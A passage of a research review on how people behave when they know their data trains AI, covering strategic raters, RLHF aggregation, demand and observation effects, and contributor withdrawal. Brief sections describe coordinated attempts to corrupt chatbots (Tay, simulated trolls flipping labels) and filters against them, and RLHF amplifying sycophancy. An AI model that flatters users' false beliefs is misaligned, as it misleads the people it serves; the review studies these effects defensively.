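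Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 point to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth almost 1 point to each. The shared second choice gives the group nearly 10 points, while letting one rater decide gives it about 1. In general, the researchers prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data it has.

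They avoid this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently. In the earlier example, it could then be both brief and warm, so the first rater would have no reason to lie about warmth. Whether the model should have more or less of each feature becomes a separate question, which a median can settle fairly safely.

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs algorithm first estimates each rater's feature weights from that rater's comparisons. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable.) It then puts a range of plausible values around each estimate and takes the median weight for each feature across raters. Finally, it chooses the policy that does best when each policy is judged by the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

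For example, suppose three raters give warmth weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.9. The mean is slightly above zero, and the first rater could make it negative by pretending to have a weight of −10. The median would still be 0.2, so a model that used the median would stay warm.

The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can occasionally let a rater gain by lying. The most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so collecting four times as many comparisons halves the limit. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the range of things the model might do.

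The algorithm's result falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount of roughly this form:

c₁ × √(d/k) + c₂ × k × √(d/n)

The first term, which comes from using a median instead of a mean, shrinks as the number of raters k grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with k unless each rater makes many more comparisons. With k = 100 raters and d = 10 features, k × √(d/n) falls to 1 only when each rater has made n = 100,000 comparisons. The algorithm may do better than this limit in practice, but the guarantee provides little assurance for datasets of ordinary size.

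The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean as more raters join, which happens if opinions are spread evenly around the mean but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +5, the mean is +1.4 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The algorithm would then remove a feature that benefits the group overall.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is more reassuring about RLHF itself. If raters always choose the answer they score higher, even when the difference is tiny, they can misreport which answer they prefer but can't exaggerate how much they prefer it. The paper shows that RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. Keeping the issues separate helps here, as it does with the median algorithm, whereas in the Borda example three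 answers competed for one first place.

Other researchers accept some manipulation and try to limit what it can achieve. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) assumes that each group of raters cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite answer. Under that assumption, a group does best by naming its favourite honestly, and it can gain only a limited amount by lying about the rest of its ranking. Developers could also pay raters in ways that reward honesty, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

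### Trolls and helpers

The strategic trainers discussed so far want a model that suits them, but others want it to behave badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case. Its users had good reason to think they were training it, since its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company apologised two days after the launch. Peter Lee, its head of research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

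Tay is weaker evidence about training data than its reputation suggests. Users could tell the bot to repeat what they had written, and Neowin reported that some of the most offensive posts came from this. A bot that repeats a sentence on request hasn't necessarily learned from it. Some users might also have been just as abusive to a bot that could not learn.

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta opened to US adults in August 2022, produced much better data on hostile users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 227,000 conversations from the chatbot's first months. It classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and estimated that about 30% of users behaved this way.

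Users could also give the bot's messages a thumbs up or down, and the researchers had crowdworkers judge a sample of those messages. If hostile users were trying to corrupt the model, they would likely have given a thumbs up to bad messages and a thumbs down to good ones.

| Bot messages | Crowdworkers' "good" verdicts in ordinary conversations | Crowdworkers' "good" verdicts in adversarial conversations |
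|---|---|---|
| No feedback from the user | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked by the user | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked "off topic" by the user | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked "nonsensical" by the user | 54.4% | 48.2% |

Even in adversarial conversations, users tended to like the better messages and complain about the worse ones. Their likes were somewhat less informative than other people's, but Xu and colleagues conclude that much of their feedback was probably genuine, which suggests that many people who insult a chatbot are not trying to mistrain it.

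Some users may still be choosing answers to steer the model, and developers would like to find them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, call honest contributors helpers and the rest trolls. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) uses "trolls" for careless users as well as malicious ones. In a test by Ju and colleagues, a classifier had to learn to recognise unsafe messages from labelled examples. The messages came from real people, but the researchers simulated the trolls by reversing 80% of the labels from half the users.

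Their filters compare labels with the predictions of a model trained on another part of the data. The filters can then remove individual labels that contradict the predictions, or all the labels from users who contradict them too often.

| Training data | Error rate of the trained classifier |
|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filter | 31% |
| Half trolls, filter removes suspicious users | 23% |
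| Half trolls, filter removes suspicious labels | 19% |
| Half trolls, filter removes both | 12% |
| Half trolls, perfect removal of the trolls' data | 8% |

Combining the two filters worked best, because even a troll gives some correct labels and a user's record helps identify which labels to doubt. The filters worked less well against other kinds of simulated troll. Against one kind, none of the six methods did better than using no filter, and five did worse.

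The filters helped much less with real feedback. When Xu and colleagues removed suspicious users from the BlenderBot data, the accuracy of their reward model rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Real users may have included far fewer liars than the simulation did, or the filter may have missed them. The test also used the crowdworkers' judgments as the correct answers, so users' sincere disagreements with them would have counted as errors.

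A filter that looks for disagreement cannot easily distinguish someone who lies about their taste from someone whose taste is unusual. Most people usually agree on whether a message is unsafe, but not on whether a chatbot should be brief or warm. Even when all the users were helpers, most of the filters slightly raised the error rate because they threw away some correct labels.

### Users who act together

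A single user has little influence over what a large platform recommends to others, but an organised group may have much more. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes campaigns in which social media users encourage one another to interact with posts they believe the algorithm suppresses. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to promote books by authors from marginalised groups. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with or avoided something to influence what other people saw.

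These users click in ways that misrepresent their taste, but not necessarily out of self-interest. Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically how such clicks can help others. Many recommender systems infer one person's taste from the behaviour of similar people. A system with too little data about a minority with unusual interests may just recommend popular items to them. If enough other users interact with a niche item, the system can start recommending it to the people who would like it. But if those other users do this too much, the system may classify them as fans of niche items and give them worse recommendations.

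The researchers tested this with records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to recommend books, then trained it again on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books also added niche ones. Recommendations for the niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy fell very little. But the researchers added the extra books to the data themselves, and a real campaign would struggle to recruit such a large share of readers. The survey and the campaigns show that people try to influence what others see, but the evidence that this works comes from mathematics and simulation.

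Organised groups could also try to influence public rankings of chatbots, which depend on visitors' votes. A median would offer only limited protection, because it reduces the influence of extreme scores but not of extra voters. In the five-rater example, three new accounts that each reported 10 would raise the median from 4 to 5.5.

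## Paid raters who guess what is wanted and contributors who withdraw

People have a reason to steer a model only if they care what it becomes, and many paid raters may not. But they need the company to accept their work and offer them more of it, so they have a reason to give the answer they think the company wants. Unpaid contributors, and workers who fear that the model will take their jobs, can instead contribute less or nothing.

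### Guessing what the client wants

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed work in the summer of 2019 at two annotation companies, which label data for other firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Clients usually sent detailed instructions, but in one project the Buenos Aires team had to invent its own categories for vehicles filmed at a petrol station. The client had given the same job to several companies and planned to hire the best one. Team members worried that they did not know what the client expected, and the analyst in charge of quality said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

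A reviewer on the team recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong, although she and the client might have just seen the images differently. When annotators could not settle a question, it went to a reviewer, then a team leader, then the quality analysts and finally the client. People at both companies defined quality more or less the same way, as doing what the client expects.

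This is a demand effect, but not necessarily an awareness effect. Many of the annotators, especially in Sofia, did not know their labels were for machine learning. They would presumably have deferred to the client just as much if the labels had been for a printed catalogue, so their deference is part of their baseline behaviour.

People who compare chatbot answers today are more likely to know what their work is for. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset of human preferences whose annotators, hired through Scale AI and Translated, all consented to the use of their data for training models. Knowing this can change what a rater thinks the client wants. Someone who expects a public chatbot to learn from their choices may assume that the company wants polite, cautious answers, and reject a blunt one that they prefer. In that case, the awareness effect works through the demand effect.

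Clear guidelines reduce the need to guess. One client of the Sofia company wanted annotators to label faces by sex, age group and one of seven ethnicities. The researchers thought these judgements were difficult, but the annotators called them easy and asked no questions. If a developer wants people to apply a fixed rule, the job requires this obedience. It becomes a problem when the developer treats the labels as independent evidence of what people see or prefer, since annotators may agree on a person's ethnicity partly because the client gave them so few options.

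### Checks that reward agreement

Some crowd workers click at random to finish sooner, so researchers have reason to check their work. For *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), researchers paid people on Prolific £6 to assess 20 dialogues, which took about 40 minutes. They accepted only people with at least 1,000 previous submissions and a 100% approval rate. They also mixed in hidden tests with expert-verified answers, and excluded anyone who agreed with the experts on fewer than 30% of these tests.

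A 30% threshold allows plenty of honest disagreement. The approval rate puts more pressure on workers, because a single rejected submission can shut them out of every job that requires a perfect record. They can't tell which items are tests, so it is safest to give the expected answer every time.

Paying for agreement would increase the pressure. Suppose a company pays 10 cents whenever a rater's choice matches the majority's. A rater who prefers answer B, but thinks there is an 80% chance the majority will pick A, can expect to earn an average of 2 cents by choosing B and 8 cents by choosing A.

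If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, 30 prefer answer B, and all choose honestly, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of about 0.85 between the answers' scores. If half of the minority choose A instead because they guess it is wanted, 85 people choose A and the gap doubles to about 1.73. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree also rises from about 58% to 75%, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would think the data had improved.

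Merely telling people that they disagree may have a similar effect. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a safety dataset in African languages, for which three native speakers of each language labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Where agreement was low, the project told the annotators so and asked them to check their labels carefully, without revealing which ones were in dispute. They then agreed almost perfectly.

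The annotators may have corrected careless mistakes, which was the purpose of the review. But each annotator could also have changed labels that seemed unusual to match what the others had probably chosen. Asking some annotators to check their work without mentioning agreement would help to separate these explanations. If correcting mistakes explains the whole increase in agreement, agreement should rise about as much in that group, provided its members check just as carefully.

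### How large demand effects tend to be

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. They used messages to change what participants believed the researchers wanted, pushing some people towards higher answers and others towards lower ones. If these messages influence people at least as much as their own guesses normally would, then the answers they would give without any guessing lie somewhere between the two averages. Across 11 classic tasks, these bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest.

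In a yes-or-no choice that would otherwise split people evenly, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations is a shift of about 6.5 percentage points. In seven experiments with around 19,000 participants in total, de Quidt and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task, the participant pool, how attentive participants were and whether they were playing for real money.

Some of the effects were much larger than the average. The *Online Appendix* by de Quidt and colleagues compares the same people's choices with and without a hint. In the dictator game, a hint to give higher answers raised the answers of 266 people by an average of 0.51 standard deviations. 180 people followed the hint, 7 did the opposite and the rest did not change their answer. In a task about taking risks, the average change was 0.38 standard deviations, with 146 of 247 people following the hint and 16 doing the opposite.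 Because so few people resist a hint they have noticed, their reactions will not cancel out those of the people who follow it.

In the ultimatum game, people who believed they were training an AI differed from uninformed people by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations in how they treated unfair offers. A typical demand effect would explain only part of that difference, but an unusually strong one could explain most of it.

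Paid raters are probably more responsive to hints than participants in these experiments. A participant who ignores a hint usually only disappoints a stranger, whereas a rater may lose work. Raters also receive corrections over weeks or months, so their guesses about what the client wants should become more accurate. But raters who guess differently push the data in different directions. If half of them think the client wants long answers and the other half think it wants short ones, the average may hardly change.

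A company could measure the effect among its own raters with the same method. It would tell one randomly chosen group that the client expects longer answers to win more often, tell another group the reverse, and compare how often each group picks the longer answer.

### Raters who know that someone is watching

People may also change their answers to protect their reputation, even when they know what the task requires. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 people in the United States to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

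Participants earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly drawn round was correct. Everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two to hear whether they had won. Half learned in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review did not affect their pay, and they had no reason to expect to meet the caller again.

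Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, repeated the task in a real labour market with 450 Upwork freelancers who had experience in data annotation or data entry. They received $10 and could be rehired at twice the pay, depending partly on a human-resources specialist's opinion. For some freelancers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

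| Participants | Whether the observer would see their use of AI advice | Switched to the AI's answer | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, paid for accuracy | No | 44.0% | 80.9% |
| Prolific, paid for accuracy | Yes | 39.5% | 78.2% |
| Upwork, hoping to be rehired | No | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Upwork, hoping to be rehired | Yes | 26.2% | 76.4% |

In both experiments, people followed the advice less when somebody would see them doing it, so they made more mistakes. They were no better at identifying the images before they saw the recommendation, so they had not made up for the advice they rejected with extra skill or effort. Almog estimates that in the first experiment, the answers people kept instead of switching were right only about 25% of the time.

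The freelancers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another round of the same job. Some also heard that the specialist knew of their good record on Upwork, but this did not make them use the advice more. Their fears had some basis. When Almog asked rehired freelancers to evaluate one another, they marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

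These experiments isolate the effect of being observed, because people in each comparison did the same task with the same AI. They do not measure the effect of believing that one's labels will train a model. In the Upwork experiment, freelancers might have avoided the AI for fear that using it would help train a replacement, so Almog tried to remove that fear by fixing the share who would receive a second job at 30%, whatever they did.

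The results also do not show which way a watched rater's answers will move. Almog's participants avoided the AI's advice because they feared that taking it would make them look unsure of their own judgement. If a manager could see how often a rater disagreed with colleagues, the same concern for appearances might lead the rater to agree with colleagues more often. The experiments do suggest that explaining how the company will judge the work is not enough to remove the effect.

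It is also unclear whether being watched changes some people's data more than others'. In the first experiment, the fall in AI use came almost entirely from non-white participants, but that was an exploratory result from a group of about 80 people. The Upwork experiment found similar effects across demographic groups.

An automated check may affect raters differently from a human reviewer. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that people produced more work when they knew an AI would evaluate it, but the work was worse for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. Such tool use is a problem for companies that pay for human judgement. The suppliers behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* took several measures to stop annotators from using language models.

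### Photographers who stopped contributing

In 2020 the free photo platform Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes how Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and colleagues compared what photographers whose work was included did next with what those whose work was left out did. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, so the researchers could use the second group to estimate what the first would have done without it.

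Photographers whose images were in the dataset uploaded around 40% fewer new images than the comparison group and were significantly more likely to leave the platform. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and so did people with more images in the dataset. Affected photographers were three times more likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that explicitly bars the use of its images for AI training.

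The researchers did not ask photographers for their reasons, but several findings suggest they were reacting to the use of their images for AI. The fall in uploads grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available and many more people understood how the dataset could be used. The same photographers' activity on Instagram did not change significantly. If they had lost interest in photography, they would probably have posted less there too, and if they had preferred another platform, they might have posted more.

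Some photographers may have objected mainly to a company giving their work to commercial users, and might have reacted the same way to a free advertising catalogue. The move to Unsplash+ does not rule this out, since professionals could have joined for the money as well as the protection. Photographers in the comparison group may also have heard about the dataset and uploaded less in case their own work was next, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

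When professionals withdraw more than amateurs do, the makeup of the collection changes. In an invented example, 20 professionals each upload 50 images a year and 80 amateurs each upload 10, for a total of 1,800. If the professionals cut their uploads by 60% and the amateurs by 15%, the total falls by 40%, to 1,080. The professionals' share of the images drops from 56% to 37%, although nobody has changed how they take photographs. For Unsplash, the researchers estimated that variety among new images fell by about 4% over three years and that repetition rose by 2.5%.

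Withdrawal distorts opinion data in the same way. Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether users find personal questions from the chatbot intrusive. Of 100 users, 40 are especially concerned about privacy.

| | Users | Find the question intrusive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about privacy | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Other users | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Everyone | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| After half of the privacy-concerned users opt out | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |

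In the last row, every remaining user has answered sincerely, yet the chatbot looks less intrusive than it is. A filter for dishonest ratings would not detect this. People who stay but censor themselves cause a similar problem that is harder to notice, because a conversation log does not record the questions a user decided not to ask.

The economic model in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* makes a more optimistic prediction, that the overall quality of contributions will rise. It considers users who contribute because they want to create something of public benefit. An AI trained on their work can produce similar contributions itself, which gives them more reason to supply the kinds that take more effort. The prediction depends on this motive, so it may not fit professional photographers, who may well upload to attract paying customers. It could fit amateurs better,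 and they did react less strongly on Unsplash, but the variety of images on the platform as a whole still declined.

### Workers who may be training their replacements

Employees have more to lose than photographers, because a record of how they do their job could help an AI do it instead. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how workers respond when they learn this. They showed 1,039 US workers one of two videos, each about two minutes long. Both showed AI systems handling customer service, expense reports and presentations, but only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of people at work.

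Both groups learned that AI could do some of their tasks, so any difference between them should come from the information about training. The video did not convince or teach everyone. On three questions about which data are most useful for building workplace AI, people who had heard about training averaged 1.5 correct answers, and the others averaged 1.0. Workers who fully understood the information about training might react more strongly.

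| What the researchers measured | Effect of learning that work data can train AI |
|---|---|
| Stated unwillingness to share knowledge with an employer | 35% higher |
| Stated intention to work more slowly, do worse work or avoid monitored systems | 19% higher, but not statistically significant |
| Actual permission to train an AI on their answers to the survey | About 3% lower, marginally significant |

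The first measure combined workers' unwillingness to record a demonstration, document their work, accept more monitoring, or share work-related information from private messages and AI chats. The percentages are relative changes, so a 35% rise from a hypothetical 20% of workers would bring the figure to 27%.

Many participants had a financial reason to refuse permission, since they earned extra money by answering surveys and the researchers described a project to build an AI that could answer surveys in people's place. Most participants agreed to share their answers anyway, whichever video they had seen. Those who had learned about AI training also asked for more pay to complete a longer survey designed for such an AI.

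Workers may therefore withhold less knowledge than they say they would. But the participants had already given their survey answers, and one more set would hardly bring an AI survey-taker closer. An experienced employee who explains how to handle the company's most difficult client gives away something much rarer. More than 80% of the participants said they had knowledge about dealing with clients that their employer had not written down.

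Cullen and colleagues also use a mathematical model to explain why withholding can be rational. Before AI, a firm that loses a worker loses everything the worker would have produced. Once an AI has learned from the worker, the firm can still produce something if the worker leaves, so the worker has less bargaining power and earns less.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. A worker can produce 100 in each of two periods and earns half of what they add to the firm's output. If they share all their knowledge in the first period, an AI can produce 60 without them in the second. The worker then adds only 40 and earns 20. If they hide half their knowledge, the AI can produce only 30, so they add 70 and earn 35. But hiding half also cuts first-period output to 50, and a firm that expects this will pay only 25.

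| | Worker's pay, first period | Worker's pay, second period | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| AI learns from a worker who does not know | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| AI learns from a worker who knows and hides half | 25 | 35 | 60 | 90 |

The worker in the last row would do better by promising to share everything in return for 50 in the first period. But the firm could not rely on that promise, because it cannot see what the worker knows. Once the first period's pay is fixed, hiding half raises the worker's later pay from 20 to 35. Both sides end up worse off than they would be without the AI. A more capable AI, or a worker who finds it hard to hide knowledge, would change the totals and could change this outcome.

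An employee who refuses to record a demonstration leaves a gap in the data, while one who deliberately performs a task badly on camera supplies a false example that a model may copy. Cullen and colleagues found only weak signs that people intended to work worse, and they did not observe anyone at work. The Unsplash photographers did change their behaviour, but they uploaded fewer images, not misleading ones. When employees refuse openly, as Meta employees did in protesting against keystroke logging, their employer at least knows that data will be missing.

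A trial that Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered in July 2026, *Creating AI Coworkers*, may provide better evidence about what employees do. A large consulting firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the teams are told that creators will receive recognition, chances of promotion and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The trial mainly measures whether people sign up, but the firm will also record how much time and data they put into training. Everyone invited knows that they would be training an AI, so the trial cannot measure the effect of knowing this, but it can show whether a share of the benefits makes people more willing to contribute. The firm also asks employees whether their decision depends on how many similar colleagues take part. An expert who expects others to train an equivalent agent anyway may see little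 point in refusing.

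## How the change reaches the model and which pipelines are most exposed

RLHF turns raters' choices into scores and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Either step can enlarge or shrink the effect of raters knowing they are training an AI. Other pipelines use human data differently, so the same change in people's behaviour can matter a great deal in one and hardly at all in another.

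### From a changed preference to a changed score

Suppose many raters compare two answers to a question about headaches, and only answer A says to see a doctor if the pain lasts. If the raters thought their choices would have no effect, 60% would choose A. Because they believe a model will learn from their choices, 70% choose it, perhaps out of caution about advice that will reach strangers. The ten-point shift is invented but not extreme. The typical demand effect in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues would move an even split by about 6.5 points.

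The Bradley–Terry formula, solved for the scores, converts the share p of raters who choose A into a gap:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at 60% and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 at 70%, so awareness has more than doubled it.

Collecting more comparisons does not remove the extra 0.44. The standard error of the share choosing A falls from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 comparisons to about 0.5 with 10,000 and about 0.05 with a million, but the estimate converges on 70%, which is still ten points away from baseline behaviour. A developer with little data might mistake this shift for chance.

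Errors that share a direction do not average out, and they can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined annotators who answered inconsistently in two RLHF datasets. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The paper did not study awareness of training, but its results show how much a dataset's labels can depend on the annotators' state of mind.

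Real reward models usually learn from many different pairs, rather than 10,000 judgements of the same one, and predict scores for new answers from what the preferred ones had in common. The extra preference for medical caution could therefore spread to questions that no rater saw, such as how to treat a paper cut. The chatbot may also drift during training towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls distribution shift. Nobody has checked whether the reward model's scores make sense for those answers.

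### How optimisation enlarges a small shift

A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would always give the highest-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that 51% and 49% of raters prefer, where the chatbot would give the first every time. If knowing that they were training an AI shifted raters' support for the first answer from 49% to 51%, the chatbot would go from always giving the second answer to always giving the first.

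Developers therefore usually include a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. Standard RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref. The developer chooses β, and a smaller β makes it cheaper to move. The best possible policy gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

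π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

With only two answers, the new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B) / β). The extra 0.44 from awareness multiplies these odds by a further exp(0.44 / β), which is about 1.6 when β is 1, 2.4 when β is 0.5 and 83 when β is 0.1.

| How often the reference model gives answer A | β | Trained model gives A, if 60% of raters chose it | Trained model gives A, if 70% of raters chose it |
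|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 37% | 98% |

Multiplying the odds by 83 does not always change the chatbot's answers much. In the third row, the raters' baseline preference was already enough to make the chatbot give A almost every time, so awareness had little left to change. Awareness matters far more in the last row, where A starts out rare and the extra 0.44 makes it the usual answer. It also matters when raters are closely divided. With β at 0.1 and an evenly balanced reference model, moving raters from 49% to 51% moves the chatbot from about 40% to about 60%.

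*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a similar path from a bias in raters to a bias in a model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper shows that, at a given β, the change in how often a model does this depends on how reward is distributed among agreeing and correcting answers, and on how undecided the reference model was. If p is the reference model's chance of agreeing, the change contains the factor p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided model and close to zero for one that almost always corrects the user. A small factor limits the change less as β falls. A model that agrees 1% of the time has a factor of only about 0.01, but it can still move far, as the last row of the table shows.

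Strong optimisation can make a model more likely to agree with users even when answers that correct them earn a higher average reward, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many correcting answers with moderately high ones. If knowing that they are training an AI changes how people score only a few unusual answers, the effect on the model could therefore be larger than the average change in scores suggests.

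A reward model can also be used for best-of-N, where the chatbot writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. As Shapira and colleagues show, the outcome then depends on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. Suppose the chatbot writes four drafts, each equally likely to be A or B. If A scores higher, the user sees A unless all four drafts are B, so A appears 94% of the time. This is true whether 60% or 70% of raters chose A, so if awareness moves A from 60% to 70%, it has no effect on what the user sees. But if awareness moves A from 49% to 51%, A becomes the higher-scoring answer, and the user sees it 94% of the time instead of 6%.

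These calculations are idealised. A real chatbot can give a huge number of answers, and their differences in accuracy, length and tone may outweigh an extra 0.44 from medical caution. The formula describes the best possible policy, which actual training only approximates. Developers can also stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say appears to be one of OpenAI's approaches. The example also assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly and is the only source of reward. If it supplies only a fifth of the total reward, the extra gap shrinks to about 0.09 and, with β at 0.1, multiplies the odds by 2.4 instead of 83.

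Xiao and colleagues argue that the training objective causes the enlargement, which would remain even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. They propose a different objective that rewards variety, so the model gives each answer about as often as raters would choose it. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch between the model and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. A model that met this goal exactly would turn a ten-point shift among raters into a ten-point shift in its answers, so it would still copy the choices people made while believing they were training an AI.

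### Whether anyone has trained models on both kinds of data

The direct test would be to collect comparisons from people who know they are training a model and people who don't, train a chatbot on each set, and compare the chatbots. No published study appears to do this for language models. The 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues included a follow-up session, but the paper does not report that session's results.

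The nearest existing test is the Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, in which agents trained by teachers and by critics played about equally well. But performance was measured by the number of rows cleared, which is a poor measure of an agent's style of play, and style is one of the main things that raters influence in a chatbot.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, traced a different kind of change through to the trained policy. They taught people the rules of a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. Alongside the routes, 39 people saw how many points each one had earned, and 43 saw each one's regret, the points lost by not making the best possible choices. The remaining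 42 saw only the routes.

These numbers matter because two sensible people can use the same rules and still disagree about which route is better. One route might have earned more points so far by collecting a coin, but head away from the destination. Another might collect nothing but reflect better decisions because it heads straight there. People who saw one of the numbers tended to choose by it, although nobody had told them to (p < 0.01 for both groups).

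Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned a reward function from each group's choices and worked out how a vehicle would drive to maximise it. When the learning algorithm was based on the assumption that people judge by the number they had seen, the vehicle drove nearly optimally more often than when the choices came from people who had seen no number. For the group that saw points earned, this advantage disappeared with the largest training sets.

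In a second experiment, the researchers taught people, ten per group, how to judge routes. Teaching them to judge by regret again led to better driving, but teaching them to judge by points earned led to comparatively poor driving. People followed the instruction more closely in both cases, so data that better fit an algorithm's assumptions do not guarantee a better result.

Everyone in these experiments knew the same rules and had the same goal, so the differences in driving came from how people expressed their judgements. This supports the second half of the path from awareness to model behaviour, in which a change in how people answer can survive training and alter what the learner does. However, the interventions were much more direct than telling people they are training an AI, and the vehicle had far fewer choices than a chatbot.

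A test with language models would need to repeat the training several times for each group of raters. Two chatbots trained on the same data can differ by chance, so comparing one chatbot from each group could not show whether the raters' beliefs caused the difference.

### Five questions to ask about a pipeline

Without that test, the best way to judge how exposed a pipeline is may be to ask how people take part in it.

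People can be told that they are training an AI without taking it in. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some players of the ultimatum game could agree to AI training and choose whether to read how their data would be used. Most agreed, and most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who did not know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

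People chose whether to read the consent form, and those who did may already have been stricter about unfair offers, which could explain some of the difference. The result still fits the earlier experiments, in which a reminder appeared in every round and was hard to miss.

People with a stake in the model have reasons to change their data that a paid rater may not have. For example, some workers fear being replaced, and some listeners want better songs.

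Sole trainers in the Frankfurt experiments behaved less selfishly than people who shared the training. A person's share of the training also determines how much their quirks affect the average. If one rater in 1,000 switches from choosing A 60% of the time to choosing it every time, the overall share of choices for A rises by only 0.04 percentage points. If all 1,000 raters shift by ten points, it rises by ten. A large workforce therefore protects against an eccentric rater but not against a reaction that most raters share. The protection against one rater also depends on how preferences are combined. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that some methods give a rater who exaggerates far more than an equal share of influence.

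When trainers can see the model respond to their feedback, they may praise the same action less as the model improves, and they can try out ways of steering it.

A changed answer does less harm if it can be exposed by a check that doesn't depend on people's opinions, such as a test that a program either passes or fails.

The table applies these questions to eight pipelines, starting with the most exposed. The order is a judgement about typical cases, because nobody has measured the awareness effect across all of them.

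| Pipeline | Knows? | Has a stake? | Weight of one person | Sees the model respond? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live feedback | Yes | Often, if they will use the agent | Very high, often the only trainer | Yes, immediately | Sometimes, if success is measurable |
| Expert-written rubrics | Yes | Often, through their profession | High on the questions they cover | Sometimes | Partial, from other experts |
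| Demonstrations | Usually | Sometimes their own job | High in small datasets | Rarely | Where the task has a clear result |
| Paid comparisons | Usually | More in their pay than in the model | Usually low | Rarely | Little, on matters of taste |
| In-product ratings | Some do | Yes, as users | Very low | Not directly | Little |
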